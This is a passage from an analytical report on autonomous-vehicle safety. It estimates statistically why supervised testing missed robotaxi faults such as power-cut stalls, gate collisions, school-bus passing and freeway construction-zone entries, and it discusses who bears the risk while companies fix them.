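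We can compare this with a hypothetical test fleet of five cars and one assistant in the same power cut. The waits in the table hold if requests arrive at random and answer times vary around 30 seconds.

| Fleet | Conditions | Requests per minute if no car waited | Most the staff can answer | Average wait for an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cars, 1 assistant | Ordinary | 0.3 | 2 | about 4 seconds |
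| 5 cars, 1 assistant | Power cut | 0.9 | 2 | about 14 seconds |
| 300 cars, 15 assistants | Ordinary | 18 | 30 | under 1 second |
| 300 cars, 15 assistants | Power cut | 55 | 30 | about 4.5 minutes |

The small fleet copes partly because it must employ at least one person, which gives it four times as many staff per car as the large fleet. On an ordinary night, the large fleet's cars still wait less than the test cars do, so size alone isn't the problem. The problem arises when all the cars need help at once for the same reason. Five test cars can never make more than five requests at once, even if they drive a million miles.

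### San Francisco's power cut, December 2025

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, an outage cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that the outage affected 130,000 customers at its peak and that videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo explained the cause three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and so many requests came in at once that a backlog built up, leaving some cars waiting on streets that were already jammed. Waymo paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and returned them to their depots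 in waves.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. An unnecessary check takes only a few seconds of somebody's time when the fleet is small, but in a large fleet the same caution can block streets across a city. A supervised test at a dark traffic signal would probably have gone well, because an individual car could usually cross.

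Waymo's remedy was to give its cars information about regional outages so that they would cross dark intersections "more decisively". In the invented example, if cars asked for help every ten minutes of driving instead of every five, the average wait would fall from four and a half minutes to well under one. The drawback is that more cars cross dark intersections without a person checking.

Waymo did not say how many cars stalled or how long they waited, so it is still unclear how badly the backlog delayed them. Fortune (2025) quoted the company as saying that most active trips had finished before the cars parked or returned to their depots. It also reported that Koopman found the scale of the disruption concerning. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) argued that Waymo should be much more forthcoming about such incidents.

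The city had foreseen the danger, but from incidents with driverless cars rather than from supervised testing. In the summer of 2023, a fire knocked out a traffic light at Scott and Oak Streets, and a Cruise car reportedly blocked the intersection for about half an hour. That October, SFCTA (2023) listed the causes of failures involving several cars at once, including power cuts at traffic signals, cellular outages and faulty fleet software.

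### Wuhan, March 2026

On the evening of March 31, 2026, driverless taxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on main roads across Wuhan. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary published a hundred days later, put the number at 80 to 100 cars. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu lists at least 100. Drivers who couldn't swerve in time rear-ended some of them, but police reported no injuries.

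One passenger said that the car's screen showed help would arrive in five minutes, but nobody had come after ten. When the passenger pressed the SOS button, an employee blamed a network fault and said it was fine to get out, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Another passenger tried the emergency button and the phone in the back, but neither helped, and the passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours until traffic police arrived to help.

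The Chinese commentary attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud computers, which made each car carry out its minimal risk maneuver where it was. That fits what the employee told the passenger. But the police finding of a system failure was only preliminary, and Baidu had not published a cause by early September. San Vicente (2026) reported in July, in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, that China had suspended robotaxi authorizations for several months. Apollo Go returned to a few outlying parts of Wuhan in August.

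If the connection did fail, more assistants would not have helped, because no car could have reached them. A draft national standard that China completed in June would require a car that loses its connection or its remote help to carry out a reasonable maneuver by itself. But stopping in a lane is also a maneuver, so the standard's effect depends largely on what regulators accept as reasonable. A car that can reach the curb unaided blocks less traffic, but it must first confirm that the way is clear, as Cruise's pull-over in October 2023 showed.

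### What the supervised logs held

Test cars record their speed continuously, so a company could have counted how often, and where, they stood still for more than, say, ten seconds without a red light or a queue ahead. These stops were frequent enough to find in ordinary testing. At Cruise's rate of one retrieval per 11,500 miles, the 50,000 supervised miles that California now requires would produce about four such stops, with only about a 1% chance of none.

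The logs were less useful for estimating how long the stops would have lasted without a safety driver. If the driver moved the car after 15 seconds, the stop would have lasted at least that long, but the car might have set off a second later or blocked the street for an hour. Companies could have found out by asking safety drivers on quiet streets not to touch the controls, doors or tablets and to let remote staff solve the problem.

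Logs from supervised cars couldn't show how firefighters would deal with an empty one. A police officer who wants a test car to move can wave at the person in the front seat. *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023) contrasted this with empty cars, for which responders had to deal with customer service staff, remote advisers and field crews. An officer directing traffic at a broken signal can't safely walk off to talk to a remote adviser about one car. Nicholson told the commission that moving the cars was not her firefighters' job, and that the companies might have avoided the trouble if they had asked the department about its work years earlier.

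Companies could have practiced for both problems. They could have run a drill with a fire crew and an empty car on a closed street to measure how long it takes to get the car out of the way. To test the call center, they could have sent its assistants hundreds of simulated requests at once, then cut the connection to a few supervised cars and watched where they stopped.

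## Why did some driving errors surface only after millions of driverless miles?

Stalls were frequent enough to find in ordinary test logs, but other faults took much longer to appear. Waymo's driverless cars had covered millions of miles before one hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards, and more than 100 million before federal investigators learned that the cars sometimes drove past stopped school buses.

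Most of the evidence comes from recall reports. When a company decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it must write a report to NHTSA describing the defect and the remedy. For robotaxis the remedy is usually a software update, which the company has often installed on every car before it files the report. Waymo's reports include clear dates and counts, but not whether the same fault had ever appeared with a safety driver aboard.

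A fault can be missing from the record of supervised testing for four reasons. Safety drivers may take over before it does any harm. The situation that triggers it may be too rare to come up in the miles driven. It may appear only later, with new software or on a new kind of road. Or people may see it but not count it because the car doesn't hit anything.

### How rare is too rare?

Suppose a fault causes *k* events in *M* million driverless miles. Its estimated rate is *k*/*M* per million miles, so 6.1 million comparable miles, the distance in Waymo's 2019 study, would produce 6.1*k*/*M* events on average. The Poisson distribution then gives:

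chance of seeing none = exp(−6.1*k*/*M*)

If the chance is high, rarity alone could explain a clean supervised record. If it is low, there must be some other explanation.

Gates and chains are the best test case, because Waymo's cars hit enough of them to estimate a rate. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 and listed seven collisions with chains or gates, the earliest in December 2022. Waymo then told the agency about nine more, the last on December 11, 2024. Nobody was hurt in any of the 16. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributed the collisions to how its system detected or responded to the barriers. Waymo finished updating its cars on December 26, 2024, and in May 2025 it filed the recall, which covered 1,212 cars.

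Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles through the end of 2024, nearly all of them in the period of these collisions. The 2019 study recorded no collision with any fixed object, in reality or in simulation. With *k* = 16 and *M* = 50, a system as prone to hitting gates as the later cars would have had a chance of exp(−1.95), or about 14%, of producing the same result.

That calculation assumes that all 16 collisions happened in driverless operation, which the recall report doesn't specify. It also assumes that the collisions were independent and happened at a steady rate, although Waymo was changing the software throughout. Chance variation in the count of 16 would by itself put the answer anywhere from 4% to 33%. "Comparable" is the most doubtful assumption, because gates and chains mostly guard parking lots and private drives. If the 2019 vans seldom entered such places, or if their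 operators drove there by hand, the chance of a clean record was higher than 14%.

At the later rate, however, the 35.2 million supervised miles in Waymo's insurance study would have included about 11 collisions with gates or chains. By the same formula, the chance of none would have been about one in 80,000. So unless the test cars avoided places with gates, some probably headed for a barrier and their safety drivers braked.

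This makes gates and chains the most likely example of a fault that takeovers hid. Waymo wrote that before NHTSA began asking, its internal safety processes had identified the problem and updates were in progress. It didn't say whether the first warning came from a safety driver's takeover or a driverless car hitting a chain. A takeover on the approach to a closed gate would have been easy to dismiss as routine, and a short replay might have ended before the car reached the gate.

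### A pickup, a pole and a police officer

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, with part of it sticking out into the next lane. A driverless Waymo approaching from behind mispredicted the pickup's movement and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and caused no injuries, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). Waymo began installing a fix nine days after the collisions and had updated all 444 affected cars by January 12.

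The two collisions came from one encounter with one badly loaded truck, so they should be counted as one event. By February 2024, Waymo's cars had driven more than 10 million miles without a driver, the television station KERO reported. At a rate of one event per 10 million miles, the chance of seeing none in 6.1 million miles is 54%. But a single event is weak evidence about a rate. The 95% interval for a count of one runs from 0.03 to 5.6, which puts that chance between about 3% and 98%.

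Waymo called such encounters "exceptionally rare", and it may be right. But the second collision suggests that a car that met the truck was likely to make the same error, since all the cars ran the same software. Two human drivers in a row would seldom make the same mistake, although people make many more kinds of mistake.

The utility pole involved a more complicated coincidence. On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it drove into a wooden pole. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to hold together:

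- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the surface where cars could drive.
- The perception software had given the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have steered around.

The crash damaged the car but hurt nobody. Waymo had driven between 10 million and 25 million driverless miles by then, so the formula gives a 54% to 78% chance that supervised testing would have shown no such error. This estimate has the same wide uncertainty as the one for the pickup.

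Searching the map would have been a better and easier way to find this fault than more test driving. Waymo's own specifications called for a hard road edge on the map near such poles, so engineers could have looked for poles without one. They improved the map after the crash, and all 672 recalled cars had the new software and map by June 6.

The third case came to light in November 2026. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a Waymo followed an officer's directions at an intersection and then had its view of the officer temporarily blocked. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Waymo had completed a fix on November 6. Its cars had driven more than 271 million driverless miles by June,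 and at a rate of one such collision in that distance, there is a 98% chance of seeing none in 6.1 million miles. But officers often direct traffic, and a test team could easily have blocked the car's view of one by parking a van between them.

### Faults newer than the test miles

Years of supervised driving provide little evidence about a mistake that a company introduced last month. Cruise's first two recalls may both have resulted from recently introduced mistakes.

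On June 3, 2022, the day after California gave Cruise permission to charge fares, one of its driverless cars began a left turn across oncoming traffic in San Francisco at about 11 p.m. According to Cruise's recall report, a safety feature called the "reflexive planner" made the car brake hard mid-turn to avoid a severe front-end collision that the system had predicted. An oncoming Toyota then changed direction and hit the car. *Cruise Updates Software in 80 Robotaxis After Crash* (Hope, 2022) reports that two people were injured.

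Euronews (2022) reported that the police report put most of the blame on the Toyota, which was doing 40 mph in a 25 mph zone. Cruise argued that its car had taken the less dangerous of two options before the Toyota changed course. That is a reasonable defense against blame, but stopping in the path of a speeding driver still reflects a bad prediction. Cruise updated the software on July 6.

The recall covered 80 units running a single release, labeled 2022.05.13. If the label is a date, the software was three weeks old when the crash happened. But Cruise identified the 80 units by checking what its fleet was running at the time, so the filing doesn't prove that older versions would have handled the turn better.

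In the second crash, on March 23, 2023, a driverless Cruise ran into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco. These buses bend in the middle, and the software had predicted the rear half's movement from that of the front half, which it could no longer see. Nobody was injured. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), Cruise recalled 300 units running software from two release lines, labeled January and February 2023.

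New software is a somewhat more likely explanation here. San Francisco has many articulated buses, and Cruise had tested among them for years. If its cars had long been unable to predict how these buses move, that should have caused trouble earlier, although safety drivers may have prevented it by braking whenever a car came too close to one.

The cause is much clearer in Waymo's school bus recall, because the company identified the software release that introduced the fault. Drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, since children may be crossing. In late 2025, some Waymos stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early.

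NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this behavior to the software release of August 20, 2025, which changed how Waymo's cars predicted what other road users intended to do. Most of the fleet received it in mid-September. The cars were already designed not to get in the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, and that feature had been present for some time without causing this behavior. After the release, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move out of the way.

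Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to its vehicles driving around stopped school buses, all between September 25 and November 14. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, or roughly 15 million miles over those seven weeks. At that rate, the chance of seeing no such violations in 6.1 million comparable miles is below 1%. The true chance is probably even lower, because not every violation leads to a citation.

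A normal round of supervised testing might still have missed the fault. The 6.1 million miles would have to be driven on the new release, which the fleet received only weeks before engineers found the problem. Over California's minimum of 50,000 supervised miles, Waymo could have expected only 0.04 cited violations. Its simulation check of each new release evidently missed the problem too. To expose it, a simulated scenario would have needed a stopped school bus and a wait long enough for the software to start factoring in that the car was in the way.

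### New roads and worse weather

Waymo's 2019 vans kept off freeways and out of heavy rain, so their record contained no direct evidence about closed freeway lanes or floods.

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, five of them on the same day. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the system either failed to recognize the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. The recall covered 3,871 cars.

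The formula can't be applied to freeways because Waymo hasn't published its driverless freeway mileage. Even with that figure, *k* = 13 would be misleading. Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days, presumably because several cars running the same software met the same closures. A supervised test fleet could drive for months without meeting such closures, or it could send a few cars past one closed ramp and find the fault immediately.

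The flood case involved one empty Waymo, which on April 20, 2026, detected potentially impassable water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), this could happen on higher-speed roads, and driving into such water can make a car lose control. Waymo had driven more than 220 million driverless miles by then, so the formula gives a 97% chance of no such event in 6.1 million miles. The fault was therefore rare enough to stay hidden even without the 2019 ban on driving in heavy rain.

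Waymo responded the same day by restricting where and when its cars could drive, to avoid a higher risk of flooding. Its recall of 3,791 cars listed this as an interim remedy while the company developed a final one.

### Errors that touch nothing

A car can illegally pass a stopped school bus or drive through a closed lane without a collision. The federal crash order and Waymo's published safety figures both depend on collisions, so a car could repeat these errors many times without raising its crash rate.

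On September 22, 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it near children who were getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm. NHTSA learned of the problem from a media report on this incident, which prompted it to open an investigation on October 17. Officials judged it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before. Waymo says the first known event from the August release happened the same day, but in its account the car slowed to 5 mph rather than stopping, so the two may be different incidents.

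School buses also carry cameras that record drivers who pass illegally. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), a November 24 email from an NHTSA official, cites 19 incidents that the Austin school district listed in a letter to Waymo. Few other traffic offenses have cameras dedicated to recording them. If a driverless car makes an illegal turn or fails to yield at a crosswalk and everyone gets out of the way, there may be no record outside the company.

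Waymo was counting these events internally. According to its recall report, engineers found the fault while analyzing "increased rates" of cars passing school buses that had their stop arms out. An increase implies that some cars had also done this with the older software.

Supervised testing would also have missed these cases for another reason. If a test car had begun to creep past a school bus, the safety driver would have braked, and a replay without that braking would most likely have shown the car passing safely. In Waymo's 2019 study, such a takeover would have been among the more than 99.9% that did not prevent any contact.

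Hard braking can go uncounted for a similar reason. In December 2022, NHTSA began investigating allegations that Cruise's cars braked too hard, after Cruise had reported crashes to which this may have contributed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* identifies the risk as a rear-end collision with a vehicle following closely. If the driver behind stops in time, there is no crash to report. The recall came only in August 2024 and covered 1,194 units. Cruise specified that it included every software version from before the company restarted supervised driving that May. California's new hard-braking reports should make this kind of fault easier to detect in supervised cars.

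The table sorts the faults by the likeliest reason that testing missed them. Several could have more than one cause.

| Fault | Known harm | What brought it to light | Chance of none in 6.1 million miles | Likeliest reason testing missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise left turn, 2022 | Two people injured | The crash | No mileage to use | New software, perhaps |
| Cruise and articulated bus, 2023 | Collision, no injuries | The crash | No mileage to use | New software |
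| Waymo gates and chains, 2022–2024 | 16 collisions, no injuries | Crash reports and internal monitoring | 14% | Takeovers, then rarity |
| Waymo towed pickup, 2023 | Two collisions, no injuries | The crashes | 54% | Rarity |
| Waymo utility pole, 2024 | One damaged car | The crash | 54% to 78% | Rarity |
| Waymo school buses, 2025 | 12 citations, no collisions | News report and internal monitoring | Below 1% | New software, and no contact to count |
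| Waymo flooded road, 2026 | One car entered a flooded road | The event itself | 97% | Rarity and new conditions |
| Waymo freeway closures, April–May 2026 | 13 entries | Internal reviews | No mileage to use | New roads, and no contact to count |
| Waymo hand signals, 2026 | One collision | The crash | 98% | Rarity |

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA recorded one injury. NHTSA and the NTSB both opened investigations, but neither has identified a defect, so the crash doesn't belong in the table yet.

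### Did the fixes hold?

Waymo finished installing its school bus fix on November 17, 2025. The Austin district reported five violations that month and another on December 1, according to CBT News. Some of the November violations may have involved cars that didn't have the update yet, but the December violation happened after the installation was complete.

On January 12, 2026, a Waymo passed a school bus again, for a different reason. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes the empty car approaching the bus in Austin from the opposite direction at about 7:55 a.m. The car was the first vehicle to stop, and it then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past with the bus's stop arms still out.

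The software fix could not have prevented the Waymo from passing the school bus, because the car had correctly stopped and then followed bad advice. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop, four of them before the Waymo moved. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often people pass school buses illegally when it decided on the recall. Waymo may well compare favorably with human drivers, but that would not show that its fix worked.

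In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether Waymo's fix for school bus violations had worked. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the known incidents came after Waymo said the fix was complete. If the agency's list includes the 19 that Austin had already documented, it must also contain well over a dozen later ones. These later incidents do not by themselves show that the fix failed, because Waymo was driving about twice as many miles a week by the middle of 2026 as it had the previous autumn, and nobody has published the violations per mile. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has had no school bus citation since March 2026. If so, either the cars' behavior has improved a great deal or fewer violations now lead to citations.

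The freeway fixes have a worse record. After the April incidents in Phoenix, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned about closures. The Bay Area incidents followed within a month. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a couple whose robotaxi sped through a construction zone that May while police chased it. Waymo stopped freeway service again, updated its software in June and resumed service on June 25.

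Between October 1 and November 6, Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times. Waymo made another change on November 6 to reduce how often its cars encountered such lanes, but on November 9 three cars drove into lanes marked closed with cones. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these 11 events. It then recalled its entire driverless fleet of 4,488 cars and took them off freeways nationwide after California's ban. By the end of November it still had no permanent remedy.

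The repeated failures suggest that "construction zone" is too broad a description of the fault. The cars missed ramp signs in one city and drove between cones in another, and fixing one error might not fix the other. The pole and the towed pickup were narrower problems, involving a few conditions that engineers could reproduce. Waymo reports no recurrence of either in the later filings.

### Who bears the risk while a company learns?

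Waymo describes its recalls as a normal part of running vehicles. Wilkins reports that a spokesperson called the two in November 2026 "standard steps" in validating and refining the technology as it moves into more complex driving environments. This view has considerable merit, since carmakers have always found some defects only after selling the cars. That same month, NHTSA was investigating a million Hondas over stop-start system failures, according to a headline in Claims Journal.

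Because robotaxi companies own their cars, they can also respond much faster than an ordinary carmaker. Waymo fixed the pole problem on its whole fleet in 16 days. Each repair protects every car, whereas a human driver's lesson from a near miss helps only that driver.

Finding rare faults under supervision would be very slow. A company must drive 30 million miles to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one event that happens once in 10 million miles. A supervised fleet of 100 cars, each covering 150 miles a day, would need about five and a half years. Meanwhile, people would keep driving themselves, and they have far more injury crashes per mile than Waymo's cars do. Waiting for every rare fault to appear under supervision would probably cause more injuries than it prevented.

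The people exposed to a new fault often did not choose the service. Unlike a passenger, who can stop using robotaxis, a child getting off a school bus or a worker behind a row of cones never made that choice. After one Waymo passed a bus while a student was still in the road, the Austin school district wrote that it could not allow the company "to continue endangering our students while it attempts to implement a fix", as quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

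The district asked only that Waymo stop driving while students were traveling to and from school until it could show that its cars would obey the law. Waymo evidently didn't agree to this for long, if at all, since one of its cars was on the road at 7:55 on a January morning. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, pointed instead to the company's low rate of pedestrian injuries, while accepting that its "behavior should be better".

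The comparison with human drivers supports keeping the service running, but not refusing a narrow restriction. If Waymo had restricted its cars only during the school run, they could have had the same low injury rate for the rest of the day. The company did restrict them after the flood and the first freeway incidents, so it considers temporary limits workable. It may have refused this one for commercial reasons, because the morning school run overlaps with the commute.

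Learning about faults in service is easier to defend for some of these faults than for others. Nobody could reasonably expect Waymo to have tested for a pickup hanging sideways off a tow truck. But learner's handbooks cover school buses, cones and police officers, and a company could borrow a school bus for testing.

Checking a fix is difficult, however. At the rate of 12 citations in 15 million miles, Waymo would have needed 3.75 million miles without a citation to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen. Its driverless fleet could cover that in about two weeks, but if the fix hadn't worked at all, the fleet would have received about three more citations on average in that time. A hundred supervised cars driving at random would have needed 250 days to cover the same distance. They could have checked the fix much faster by following school bus routes in the morning and afternoon, with safety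 drivers told to wait a moment before intervening when no child was near, and to log every time the car tried to move.
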